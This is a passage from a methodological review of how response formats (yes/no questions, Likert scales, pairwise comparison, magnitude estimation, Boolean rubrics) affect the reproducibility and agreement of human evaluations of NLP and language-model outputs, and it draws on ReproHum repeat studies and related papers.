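| Number of supported facts | Count, 0–20 | 131 / 167 / 144 | 3 | 11.9 | |
| Naturalness of speech | Better of two, or tie | 34 / 157 / 37 | 3 | 14.6 | |
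| Plausibility (similes) | Yes/no | 7 / ? / 45 | 3 | 15.7 | |
| Plausibility (idioms) | Yes/no | 4 / ? / 35 | 3 | 18.4 | |
| Conciseness | Better of two | 206 / 262 / ? | 3 | 20.5 | |
| Coherence | Better of two | 206 / 262 / ? | 3 | 21.1 | |
| Fluency of text continuations | Better of two, or tie | ? / 96 / 90 | 3 | 22.0 | 2/4, 2/4 |
| Grammaticality | Better of two | 206 / 262 / ? | 3 | 22.4 | |
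| Readability of questions and answers | 1–5 | 5 / 5 | 2 | 25.9 | 3/3 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 1–4 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 3 | 26.9 | 3/3, 3/3 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | Rank three | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 28.2 | 3/3, 1/3 |
| Meaning kept by restyled sentences | Slider, 0–100 | 6 / 6 | 2 | 29.9 | 6/15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | Better of two | 4 / 4 / 4 | 3 | 33.9 | 1/1, 0/1 |
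| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 1–5 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 3 | 55.5 | 12/21, 18/21 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | Yes/no | 2 / 2 | 2 | 58.7 | 1/3 |
| Number of contradicted facts | Count, 0–20 | 131 / 167 / 144 | 3 | 84.8 | |
| Number of redundancies | Count | 2 / 2 | 2 | 149.7 | 11/15 |

Belz and colleagues write that seven of the eight experiments with a CV* under 11 had three or fewer response values. Their table appears to contain nine such experiments. The two exceptions are the seven-point clarity scale and the ranking of four medical texts.

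Seven out of nine is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 17 of the 26 experiments had three or fewer values. Nine experiments drawn at random from the table would include at least seven with three or fewer values about 30% of the time.

Averages give a fuller picture, and they vary a great deal between formats that all count as having few options:

| Response options | Experiments | Range of CV* | Mean CV* |
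|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of four | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rating of 0, 1 or 2 | 3 | 2.8–9.9 | 6.6 |
| Better of two | 6 | 4.1–33.9 | 18.0 |
| Better of two, or tie | 2 | 14.6–22.0 | 18.3 |
| Yes/no | 4 | 10.5–58.7 | 25.8 |
| Rank three | 1 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| **All with three or fewer values** | **17** | **1.1–58.7** | **17.5** |
| **Longer scales and the ranking of four** | **6** | **3.4–55.5** | **24.6** |
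| **Counts** | **3** | **11.9–149.7** | **82.1** |

Experiments with three or fewer values have an average CV* about seven points lower than those with longer scales, but the standard error of that difference is about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. Much of the difference also comes from the ratings of meeting summaries. Without that experiment, the average for longer scales falls from 24.6 to 18.4. These averages also mix CV* values calculated from two studies with values calculated from three, which Belz and colleagues warn are not directly comparable.

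Yes/no questions had an average CV* of 25.8, slightly worse than the longer scales, because of one bad result. The other three averaged 14.8, but none of the four was under 10. Among questions with few options that judged outputs one at a time, the best results came from graded ratings of 0, 1 or 2. Those three experiments all come from the same paper, so something else about that paper may explain their results.

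Counts were the least reproducible overall. The same crowd workers counted the facts in a text that the source data supported and the facts that the data contradicted. The CV* was 11.9 for supported facts and 84.8 for contradicted ones. Both counts used the same format, so the number of possible answers can't explain the difference.

### A yes/no question that failed and a seven-point scale that worked

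In the worst of the yes/no experiments, three systems had each defined 50 scientific terms, once in simple language and once in technical language. Two raters read all 300 definitions and said whether each contained factually incorrect information. They could search the internet if they were unsure. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, repeated this with two psychology PhD students. The table gives the share of definitions that both raters marked as wrong, along with the results when Belz and colleagues gave the same task to language models:

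| System | Original raters | New raters | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 25% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 85% |

The original raters found large differences between the systems, but the new raters found almost none. When Florescu and colleagues counted every definition that at least one rater had marked as wrong, all three systems came out at exactly 78%. Strictness can't fully explain the change, because a stricter pair would also have found more errors in DExperts' definitions.

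The two pairs of raters found errors in different places, but agreement within each pair gave little sign of this. The original raters agreed on 80% of the definitions and the new ones on 76%, although Krippendorff's alpha fell somewhat more, from 0.59 to 0.47.

The question may have been less clear than it looked. The new raters told Florescu and colleagues that incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies were hard to judge. Some outputs were also barely coherent. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) reprint a technical definition of distributed computing that DExperts generated: "In computer science and communication between-Consequently-integrates." One rater might call that false, while another might say it makes no claim. This is a guess, but it would help explain why DExperts was the only system whose error rate fell.

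Knowledge of the subject probably mattered as well. When two medical students judged the 174 medical definitions, their alpha was 0.68. Two physics experts reached 0.79 on 42 physics definitions, but that means little because they both marked 39 of the 42 as wrong, so the figure depends entirely on the other three.

The language models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. Belz and colleagues think this makes the original result more likely to be right, but they stress that the new raters may have been an unusual pair rather than careless. Each study had only two raters, so one unusual pair is enough to overturn the result.

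The seven-point scale was tested under much more favourable conditions. Sixty people rated the clarity of short texts from six sources, and sixty different people later rated the same texts. No source's mean rating changed by more than 0.29, and two of the six hardly changed. CV* was 3.4, lower than for any yes/no question. The order of the sources was less stable, with 12 of the 15 pairs unchanged. However, the original means all lay between 4.90 and 5.42, so small changes could easily reorder them.

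### Raters, comparisons and difficulty

The contrast between two raters and sixty fits a general pattern in the table. Outside the counting tasks, CV* averaged 27.9 in experiments with six or fewer raters and 12.7 in those with seven or more. That gap is about twice the gap between short and long scales.

Longer scales were also more likely to have few raters. Four of the six experiments with longer scales had six or fewer, compared with six of the 17 with three or fewer values. Separating the two factors changes the picture (the number of experiments is in brackets, and experiments whose panels varied in size count by their larger panel):

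| | Six or fewer raters | Seven or more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer values | 23.4 (6) | 14.2 (11) |
| Longer scales and the ranking of four | 34.5 (4) | 4.7 (2) |

With small panels, experiments with fewer options had better results, but three of the six experiments in the top left cell are the 0–2 ratings from a single paper. The other three average 40.3, worse than the longer scales. With large panels, longer scales did better, though only two experiments are in that cell. The table is too small to show that longer scales are better with enough raters, but it contains no evidence that they are worse.

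Relative judgement might also explain why some evaluations reproduce better. Belz and colleagues report an average CV* of 16.4 when raters compared outputs with one another and 23.1 when they assessed each output directly. However, ten of the 11 relative designs had three or fewer values, so the effect of relative judgement is hard to separate from the effect of having few values. Among experiments with three or fewer values, the averages were nearly the same, at 17.4 for relative designs and 17.6 for absolute ones.

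Short scales look best when only absolute judgements are compared. Judgements on scales with three or fewer values averaged 17.6, and those on longer scales averaged 28.3. But four of the five longer scales had six or fewer raters, and the short scales include the three 0–2 ratings.

In three experiments, raters judged whether a rewritten text kept the meaning of the original. In two of them, raters chose the better of two paraphrases, and CV* was 4.1 and 6.2. In the third, they used a slider from 0 to 100, and CV* was 29.9. The system with the highest score in the original slider study (about 90) had the lowest in the repeat (about 46). The number of raters may explain some of the difference between comparisons and sliders, because the slider studies had only six raters each, while the repeats of the paraphrase experiments had 120 or more.

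Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, ran one of those paraphrase repeats and showed that a large number of judgements can reproduce a result even when raters agree only moderately (a kappa of 0.54). Three people judged every pair of paraphrases for 200 questions, so each system took part in 1,800 comparisons. The best system won 78.5% of its comparisons, almost the same as the 79% implied by its original score.

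Belz and colleagues also find that mentally demanding judgements tend to reproduce worse than simple ones. To rate how informative a meeting summary was, raters had to compare the one-paragraph summary with a transcript several pages long. The mean rating of a human-written summary was 4.70 in the original study, 4.60 in one repeat and 2.40 in the other. Raters would still have had to read the transcript to answer a yes/no version of the question. The question about errors in definitions was also demanding, and having only two possible answers did not make the right one easier to identify.

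Differences between laboratories can be larger than any of these effects. Two laboratories repeated the readability ratings of questions and answers using the same 1–5 scale. One got a CV* of 25.9 against the original and the other got 4.8, although both ranked the systems in the same order. The summary table includes only the 25.9 result. Using the 4.8 result instead would lower the average for longer scales from 24.6 to 21.1.

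The overviews give separate results from two laboratories for eight experiments, including this one. The two laboratories' CV* values differed by at least 14 points in all but the two paraphrase experiments. A seven-point difference between groups of formats is small in comparison.

Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, also could not reproduce the results of a pairwise experiment, in which raters chose the more fluent of two text continuations or called them equal. Their raters called the continuations equal in 20% of comparisons, against about 37% in the original experiment and 30% in another laboratory's repeat. In the experiment on fact-checking explanations, even the original scores were uncertain. Both teams that repeated it recalculated those scores from the raw answers, and their results differed from the published figures and from each other.

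### How CV* favours some designs

CV* depends on where a scale starts. In the best–worst experiment, raters picked the best and worst of four summaries, and a system's score was the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst. One system scored 0.06 in the original study and 0.08 in the repeat. The unadjusted scores give a CV* of about 28, because the difference between them is large relative to their mean. But scores can run from −1 to 1, so Belz's method adds 1 to each so that the scale starts at 0. The scores become 1.06 and 1.08, and CV* falls to about 2.

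The shift is reasonable, since without it a score near zero would produce an enormous CV* for no good reason. But it can also make a format look less reliable. Shifting the 1–5 readability ratings down by one raises their CV* from about 19 to 26. So a CV* of 2 from one format and 26 from another don't measure unreliability on the same scale.

Relative designs also prevent a strict panel from lowering every score. Every time one system wins a pairwise comparison, another loses, so when all systems appear equally often their average win rate is always 50%. On a graded scale, a strict panel can lower every score, as happened when Li and colleagues repeated the fluency ratings of scientific definitions. All three systems' means fell, from 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 to 3.02, 2.40 and 1.81, but the order stayed the same. CV* for this pair of studies was about 41, which counts as poor reproducibility.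 If raters had compared the definitions in pairs, the change in strictness would not have affected the scores.

Raters can produce a low CV* without telling the systems apart. If everyone in the paraphrase experiment had tossed a coin, the 1,800 comparisons per system in each study would have kept every win rate close to 50%, and CV* would have averaged about 2.6, lower than the real raters' 4.1. The real raters put the four systems in the same order in all three studies, which is much better evidence of reliability than the CV* because it would happen by chance only about once in 576 attempts.

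For yes/no questions, CV* depends on which answer the researcher counts. Social acceptability had a CV* of 10.5 because Belz and Thomson compared the percentages of acceptable statements, which were between 65% and 75%. The percentages of unacceptable statements contain the same information, but they are smaller, so the same differences are larger in proportion:

| Yes/no experiment | What the score counts | CV* |
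|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | Acceptable statements | 10.5 |
| Social acceptability | Unacceptable statements | 25.6 |
| Errors in definitions | Definitions that both raters marked as wrong | 58.7 |
| Errors in definitions | All other definitions | 42.7 |
| Errors in definitions | Definitions that at least one rater marked as wrong | 39.5 |
| Errors in definitions | Definitions that both raters accepted | 71.1 |

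For each experiment, the raters' answers are the same in every row. Counting unacceptable statements would move social acceptability from near the top of the 26 experiments to about the same place as the readability ratings. The failed question about definitions could have had a CV* from 39.5 to 71.1, depending on how the researcher combined the two raters' answers and which way she counted them.

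The same problem makes some of the counting results look worse than they are. In the experiment on redundancies, the original raters found none in the outputs of three systems, and the new raters found between 9 and 13. With two studies, any change from zero gives the maximum CV* of 199.4, whether the new count is 1 or 100. The repeat still ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and the correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.99.

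### Fewer options and the order of systems

The case for short scales is even weaker by P than by CV*. The readability ratings with a CV* near 26 preserved the order of all three systems, as did both repeats of the fluency ratings on a 1–4 scale.

When an experiment is repeated twice, the repeat with the better CV* can have the worse P. One repeat of the meeting summary evaluation had a CV* of 52 against the original and kept 12 of 21 pairs in the same order. The other had a worse CV* of 71 but kept 18 of 21. In the pairwise evaluation of summary quality, the repeat with scores closer to the original's reversed the order of the two systems, while the other preserved it.

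Rankings are available for eight of the experiments with three or fewer values and all six with longer scales. If every experiment counts equally, short scales preserved the order of 71% of system pairs on average, and longer scales preserved 82%. If every pair counts equally, short scales preserved 81% and longer scales 72%. The result reverses because the short-scale experiments with the highest percentages compared more systems than those with the lowest. Neither group therefore has a consistently higher P. The two yes/no questions with published rankings preserved the order of three of their six pairs, about what random ordering would produce.

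P also has weaknesses, especially when systems are nearly tied. In the original study of social acceptability, the three systems scored 75.30%, 74.66% and 74.66%. Because these scores were so close, we can infer little about the raters from the repeat's failure to reproduce the order of one of the three pairs.

Some of the papers used more than one format on the same systems, so the formats can be compared without differences in output quality. The social acceptability paper also asked for ratings of overall quality on a five-point scale. Belz reports that the same repeat reversed the order of the three systems on quality, with a CV* of 44.8, far worse than the yes/no result. Florescu and colleagues' raters also scored the severity of the error, from 1 to 4, in each definition they thought was wrong. Their alpha for severity was 0.13, against 0.55 in the original study, a much steeper fall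 than for the yes/no question.

But the paper on scientific definitions also contains the strongest counterexample. Two raters judged the same 300 definitions for fluency on a four-point scale, and both repeats put the three systems in the original order. The yes/no question about errors did not reproduce that order with the same number of raters. These comparisons use the same outputs, but the question changes along with the scale. Raters can judge a definition's fluency by reading it, but they may need a search engine or a medical degree to judge whether it is true.

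## What happens when the same outputs are judged on different scales?

The cleanest way to test a response scale is to keep the outputs and the question the same and change only the answers raters can give. Few researchers have done this with a yes/no question, and they found that it had little or no advantage.

In *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (2021), Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues had crowd workers judge 360 answers that the language model T5-11B had written to questions from the ARC-DA dataset. Three workers judged each answer on each of two scales, one binary and one with five categories from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers repeated this on three different weekdays, always starting at 10 a.m. They converted the judgements to numbers from 0 to 1, with the five categories spaced 0.25 apart, and combined them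 by averaging or by majority vote.

Khashabi and colleagues measured how much the model's overall score varied from day to day, not how often raters agreed. The score was broadly stable whichever scale and method of combining ratings they used. Averaging ratings on a five-category scale gave slightly more stable scores than the other combinations, contrary to the claim for binary questions.

But that small advantage may be partly a result of arithmetic. If 80% of answers to a yes/no question are yes, the standard deviation of a single judgement is 0.40. Raters using five categories could produce the same average of 0.80 with 40% "strongly agree", 40% "agree" and 20% "neutral", and the standard deviation would be only 0.19. Averages are steadier when the individual judgements lie closer together. However, a scale that narrows the spread of judgements may also narrow the gap between a good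 system and a bad one. Khashabi and colleagues tested only one system, so their experiment can't show which scale is better for distinguishing between systems.

### One label per item

The number of labels per answer mattered more than the scale. With a budget of 360 labels, an evaluator can collect three for each of 120 answers or one for each of 360. Khashabi and colleagues simulated both policies by drawing 500 samples from their data. Collecting one label per answer gave noticeably steadier scores on both scales.

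This follows from how the variance of an average breaks down. If k raters each judge n answers, then:

variance of the average = (variance between answers) / n + (variance between raters) / (n × k)

The budget fixes n × k, so the second term is the same under both policies, while the first term shrinks as n grows. Suppose that 80% of judgements are yes, which gives a total variance of 0.16, and half of that variance comes from real differences between the answers. The average then has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points with 120 answers and three raters each, and 2.1 points with 360 answers and one rater each.

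The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. Every single-label sample covered all 360 answers, so only the choice of rater varied, whereas each triple-label sample covered a random selection of 120. In a new evaluation, the 360 questions would also be a random selection. Identifying individual bad answers still takes several opinions on each answer.

With single labels, raters also no longer judge the same answers, so researchers can't use low agreement to spot a careless rater. GENIE's leaderboards, which use five categories, averaging and single labels, therefore include test questions. Some have a correct reference answer, and others have an answer that belongs to a different question. In an evaluation of translation systems, Khashabi and colleagues used these questions to find and remove five unreliable workers out of 88. Five is a small share, but in earlier experiments such workers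 had completed up to half of the tasks.

### Agreement on two levels, a few or a hundred

People who evaluate search engines also have to choose a scale when they ask raters whether the documents an engine returned are relevant to a query. *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2021) compares crowd workers' judgements on a two-level scale, a four-level scale, a scale from 0 to 100, and magnitude estimation, in which a rater gives the first document any positive number and scores later ones in proportion. The data, described in more detail in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), cover 4,269 documents for 18 search topics, with ten workers judging each document on each scale.

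Workers agreed with one another more on the finer scales, but agreed with experts about equally well on all the scales. The choice of coefficient could explain some of the higher agreement among workers. *Cheap IR Evaluation* measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. If that alpha gives less weight to small disagreements, the weighting raises it on finer scales, just as quadratically weighted kappa is higher with five options than with two in the normal model. Even so, these data contain no sign that two levels made the workers more consistent.

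Workers also favoured a few of the 101 options on the 0–100 scale, with 41% of scores at either 0 or 100 and 60% at multiples of ten. Many workers seem to have treated the slider almost as a yes/no question, using intermediate scores for documents they found harder to judge.

The documents also show how much depends on the cut point of a binary question. The official assessors had judged relevance as yes or no. Other experts later judged 805 of the same documents on four levels, from not relevant to highly relevant. *Cheap IR Evaluation* merges these four levels into two in each possible way and compares the result with the official labels:

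| Lowest level counted as relevant | Alpha with the official yes/no labels |
|---|---|
| Marginally relevant | 0.60 |
| Relevant | 0.14 |
| Highly relevant | −0.36 |

The official assessors evidently used a low threshold for relevance, and a researcher who assumed a higher one would conclude that the two groups of experts hardly agreed. Measured agreement also depends on which documents are included. The second group never judged another 3,076 documents that have official labels. Assuming that all of these are irrelevant raises the best alpha from 0.60 to 0.88 without any new judgements.

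A harder task produced low agreement on every scale. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), about 600 American crowd workers judged the truth of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Workers used three levels, six levels or a slider from 0 to 100, and ten people judged each statement on each scale. Alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131, so having only three options did not make it much easier to agree. The statements came from people, not AI, but checking a chatbot's factual claims is a similar task.

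Average scores on any two of these scales correlated at only about 0.35 to 0.6. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues take this to indicate that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. However, disagreement between raters alone could explain the low correlations. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average scores of two panels of ten raters using the same scale would correlate at only about 0.41 to 0.60.

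### A wider range is not the same as more options

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks, which covered tasks such as judging summaries, chatbot answers and toxic statements. Every student scored every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in three randomly ordered blocks. Six language models scored the same items. The experiment is not evidence in favour of short scales, although it is easy to mistake it for that.

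The paper's subtitle announces that alignment between people and language models is highest on the 0–5 scale. That is a different matter from whether people agree with one another. The table separates the two, using intraclass correlations:

| Scale | All 12 people | Six men | Six women | People's average against models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.836 | 0.932 | 0.805 |
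| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.840 |

The human panel was almost equally reliable on all three scales. Its reliability figures appear to describe the panel's average rating, since they fall by about the expected amount when the panel is split in half. If so, the reliability of a single person would be about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on the 0–10 scale and 0.63 on the 0–100 scale. The 0–100 scale was nearly as reliable as the 0–5 scale, though it should have been the least reliable if having fewer options helped.

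The dip on the 0–10 scale comes almost entirely from the men, and there were only six of them, so one or two unusual raters could have caused it. Differences between tasks were larger. On the 0–5 scale, the panel's reliability ranged from 0.881 for items from TruthfulQA, which concerns common misconceptions, to 0.978 for judging how similar two sentences are.

In the experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues, raters could give fractions on every scale. Someone who would give an output 74 out of 100 could give it 3.7 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale did not limit raters to six answers. The researchers allowed fractions so that they could isolate the effect of the numerical range. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether to offer two options or six.

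### Ratings, magnitudes and rankings

Experiments on response formats need replication as much as the evaluations they are supposed to improve. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of judging replies to 50 Reddit conversations. Three dialogue models wrote the replies, and a human reply served as a reference. A different group of 40 crowd workers used each format to judge the replies' readability and coherence.

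Santhanam and Shaikh had four groups judge the same replies using different methods. One group rated each reply from 1 to 6. Two groups used a form of magnitude estimation, scoring each reply relative to the human one. For the first of these groups, the human reply always had a value of 100, and for the second, an automatic metric set its value. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst, which they call best–worst scaling. Agreement was lowest on the six-point scale, and Santhanam and Shaikh recommended continuous scales.

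*A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues, 2022) repeated all four versions with 40 to 42 new people each. The first two columns below give the intraclass correlation for agreement. The last column gives the correlation between the replies' average scores in the two studies. Each cell lists readability first, then coherence.

| Format | Original | Repeat | Average scores, original against repeat |
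|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| Magnitude, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.39 / 0.77 |
| Magnitude, reference set by a metric | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.47 / 0.61 |
| Ranking | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.72 |

The six-point scale went from last to joint first for readability and from last to first for coherence. Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference fell from first to last for readability. The six-point scale also did best on both qualities in the last column, which is the most direct evidence of replication, but only when scores were averaged. When Braggaar and colleagues instead used the most common score for each reply, the correlations for the six-point scale fell to 0.22 and 0.39, below those for ranking (0.49 and 0.48).

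There are reasons to distrust the original result for magnitude estimation. Santhanam and Shaikh mark its coefficient of 0.95 as not statistically significant, which is strange for such a high value from 40 raters. In their data, readability and coherence correlated at nearly 0.8 in both magnitude formats, but in the repeat study they correlated at 0.06 and 0.24. Braggaar and colleagues also could not reproduce the original study's conversion of the raw magnitude scores.

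Large panels make all four formats look more reliable than they are for a single rater. In the repeat, agreement on the six-point readability scale was 0.60 among nine slower raters and 0.83 among 33 faster ones, and panel size alone would produce about that difference. If the coefficients describe panel averages, a single rater's reliability for readability was between 0.03 and 0.32 in the original and between 0.10 and 0.14 in the repeat. The formats differed much less in the repeat, and none of them made individual judgements dependable.

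Best–worst scaling did better in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), which compares it with ratings of how positive or negative words and phrases are, using the same total number of judgements for both. Best–worst scaling was significantly more reliable, especially when there were no more than about five judgements per item. This makes sense because a rater who picks the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. The dialogue studies had 40 people judge every reply, so any such advantage would have been smaller there.

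### Which system comes out on top?

Two scales may favour different systems even if raters are equally consistent on both. When Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro used the relevance judgements to rank search engines, the finer scales consistently produced rankings with higher correlations. An earlier study, *On crowdsourcing relevance magnitudes for information retrieval evaluation* (Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2017), found that rankings based on binary, ordinal and magnitude judgements differed substantially, particularly among the top systems.

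*Cheap IR Evaluation* reports a Kendall's tau of 0.677 between the ranking of search engines from magnitude estimation and the official ranking, which means that the two put about 84% of pairs in the same order. The disagreement could come from the scale or from the judges, since crowd workers made the magnitude estimation judgements and experts made the official ones. The rankings from magnitude estimation and the 0–100 scale, both based on crowd workers' judgements, matched each other more closely than either matched the experts' ranking.

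*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues from the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, compares four formats for judging the same outputs. The researchers collected 20 answers each from GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base to a question about an internal web page, then chose each model's best and worst. Twenty people judged these eight texts on qualities such as correctness and fluency. Five people used each format: yes/no with an "I don't know" option, a five-point rating, pairwise comparison, and picking the best and worst of four.

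GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral last in all four formats. Luminous ranked above Llama in pairwise comparison but below it in the other three. These rankings would give a Kendall's tau of 0.67 between pairwise comparison and best–worst scaling, but Popp and colleagues report no correlation between the two at the model level, so the finer details of the rankings are unclear. GPT-4's position also depends partly on which texts were chosen. Other models produced the highest-rated answers, but their worst answers were much worse than GPT-4's.

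Popp and colleagues did not measure reliability. They did estimate how many raters each format would need to find differences between the four models, and what this would cost at €12 an hour:

| Format | Average time | Raters needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Yes/no or "I don't know" | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
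| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

By this estimate, yes/no questions need 12 times as many raters as a five-point scale. It is plausible that they need more, because a yes/no answer carries less information about how good a text is, but a 12-fold difference is hard to believe as a general rule. In the normal model, two options needed only about twice as many raters as five to reach the same reliability. The estimates also rest on effect sizes from five people per format, and an unusual group of five could change them greatly.

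### How raters experience the options

Two of the five people who used the yes/no format in the Fraunhofer study complained that it was too coarse and suggested adding answers such as "partly true". Most of those who used the five-point scale approved of it, and the complaints from that group were mainly about having to scroll up and down the page.

Workers may also fail quality checks more often on very fine scales. In the study of political statements, 12% failed with three levels, 14% with six and 22% with the 0–100 slider. To pass, a worker had to score an obviously true statement higher than an obviously false one. Because ties counted as failures, someone choosing levels at random would fail two-thirds of the time with three levels but only about half the time with the slider's 101. Chance therefore does not explain the slider's higher failure rate, which suggests that some workers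 found the slider harder to use.

The clearest support for a binary question comes from a study of conversation. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had professional writers compose dialogues and asked language models to supply the next turn at each point. Five people compared each model's turn with the writer's. Two paid pilot studies helped decide which scales to use, and the result was a different number of options for each quality:

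| Quality | Response options |
|---|---|
| Similarity of content | Five |
| Similarity of style | Three |
| Whether the turn was a reasonable continuation | Two |

Pilot participants found five levels of style confusing. For reasonableness, Subasic and colleagues tried pairwise comparisons and scales with more than two options before settling on a binary label. They concluded that people usually see a turn as either making sense or not, so raters were inconsistent when they had to choose the more reasonable of two sensible turns.

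This is a good argument against forced comparisons of reasonableness, but a weaker one against graded ratings. If two turns are equally sensible, raters have no basis for choosing between them, and their disagreement may correctly reflect that neither is better. Subasic and colleagues also give only qualitative reasons. Raters in the full study had an average kappa of 0.33, but this average does not show whether they agreed more on the binary question than on the graded ones.

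The models also scored nearly the same on the binary label for reasonableness, while the graded questions about content and style put older models well below newer ones. Subasic and colleagues say the reasonableness scores were similar because the models nearly always produce a reasonable reply. If so, the yes/no question may have been easy for raters to understand but of little use for ranking the models.

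## Is the gain due to yes/no answers or to more specific questions?

When evaluators switch from graded ratings to yes/no answers, they usually also replace one broad question about an output's quality with many narrow ones about what it contains. If agreement then improves, the cause could be fewer options, narrower questions, or both.

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot how he should start exercising. His health data show that he takes insulin, walks about 3,000 steps a day, and has an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 8.1%. The chatbot tells him that 8.1% is higher than most doctors would like and suggests a ten-minute walk after each meal. It doesn't mention his step count or warn him that exercise can cause dangerously low blood sugar in people who take insulin.

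An evaluator could ask, "How well does this answer take account of the user's health, from 1 to 5?" Ana gives it a 2 because of the missing warning. Ben gives it a 4 because the advice is realistic and uses the man's test result. Or the evaluator could use a Boolean rubric, a list of specific yes/no criteria:

| Criterion | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refer to the user's HbA1c? | Yes | Yes |
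| Does it refer to his step count? | No | No |
| Does it recommend a specific amount of exercise? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it warn about low blood sugar? | No | No |

Ana and Ben now agree on every question in the rubric, and the answer scores 2 out of 4. They still disagree about how much the missing warning matters, but nobody asked them about that because the rubric's designer had already decided to give it the same weight as the step count.

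The number of options and the breadth of the question can vary separately:

| | Yes or no | 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad question** | Does the answer take good account of the user's health? | How well does the answer take account of the user's health? |
| **Narrow question** | Does the answer warn about low blood sugar? | How clearly does the answer warn about low blood sugar? |

Most studies that favour Boolean rubrics compare the top right cell with the bottom left. To isolate the effect of yes/no answers, a researcher would have to compare two cells in the same row.

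A rubric's total score isn't binary either. With four criteria it can take five values, as many as the original scale, and a total can be more reliable than the answers that go into it. Suppose that two raters' answers to the same criterion correlate at r. Answers to different criteria correlate at b if they come from different raters and at w if they come from the same rater. If all the criteria vary equally, the two raters' totals over m criteria correlate at:

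[r + (m − 1)b] / [1 + (m − 1)w]

If r is 0.5 and both b and w are 0.2, totals over 15 criteria correlate at 0.87, although each answer is no more reliable than before. If the criteria are unrelated, b and w are zero and the totals correlate at only 0.5.

### Google's rubrics for health answers

The best-known evidence for Boolean rubrics comes from a Google paper, *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Faranesh et al., 2025). It compared Boolean rubrics with Likert ratings, in which people choose a point on a labelled scale. The questions were about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, obesity and heart disease.

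According to a company article of the same name (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), the team started with criteria that called for graded ratings or written comments, and rewrote them over several rounds as narrower yes/no questions. These "Precise Boolean" rubrics had too many criteria for people to complete at a reasonable cost, so the team made an adaptive version that keeps only the criteria relevant to a particular question and answer. Three medical experts decided by majority vote which criteria were relevant. The team also had Gemini, Google's language model, make the same decisions, and it was right 77% of the time.

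Experts, non-experts and an automated rater all used the rubrics. Intraclass correlations were significantly higher with the rubrics than with Likert ratings, and the adaptive version took about half as long as Likert ratings. The time saving comes from removing irrelevant criteria, not from the yes/no format, since the full list of criteria was too slow for people to use. A person or a model also has to choose the relevant criteria first.

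Agreement improved just as much when Gemini chose the criteria, even though it was wrong about nearly a quarter of them. Using Gemini for this step makes the method cheaper. The result also suggests that raters can agree well on a list that includes irrelevant questions or omits relevant ones.

The team also tested whether the scores fell when answers got worse. It chose 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and severe obesity from a larger study, and had a language model answer health questions for each of them twice. The team included all the person's health data in one prompt, but left key biomarkers out of the other and told the model not to use personal data. Boolean scores were consistently and clearly higher for the answers written with all the data, while the difference in Likert scores was smaller and inconsistent.

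An automated system did all the scoring in this test, so the results don't show that people would notice the difference. The test also suits a checklist, because if some criteria ask whether an answer uses the person's biomarkers, removing the biomarkers lowers the score almost automatically. A graded question about biomarker use might have detected the change too.

The Google study is good evidence for combining narrow questions, yes/no answers and selection of relevant criteria, but it can't show which of these produced the gain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, nevertheless cites it to support the claim that yes/no checks remove ambiguity "at its root".

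### Labelling what chatbots do

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared four methods of evaluating chatbots, using the same 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. Annotators from the company SurgeHQ judged the conversations. In the new method, ABC-Eval, they said whether each chatbot turn showed any of 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user or contradicting an established fact. The other three methods covered eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency.

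| Method | Median time per conversation | Chatbot pairs distinguished (out of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels for each turn (ABC-Eval) | 25.6 minutes | 3.3 |
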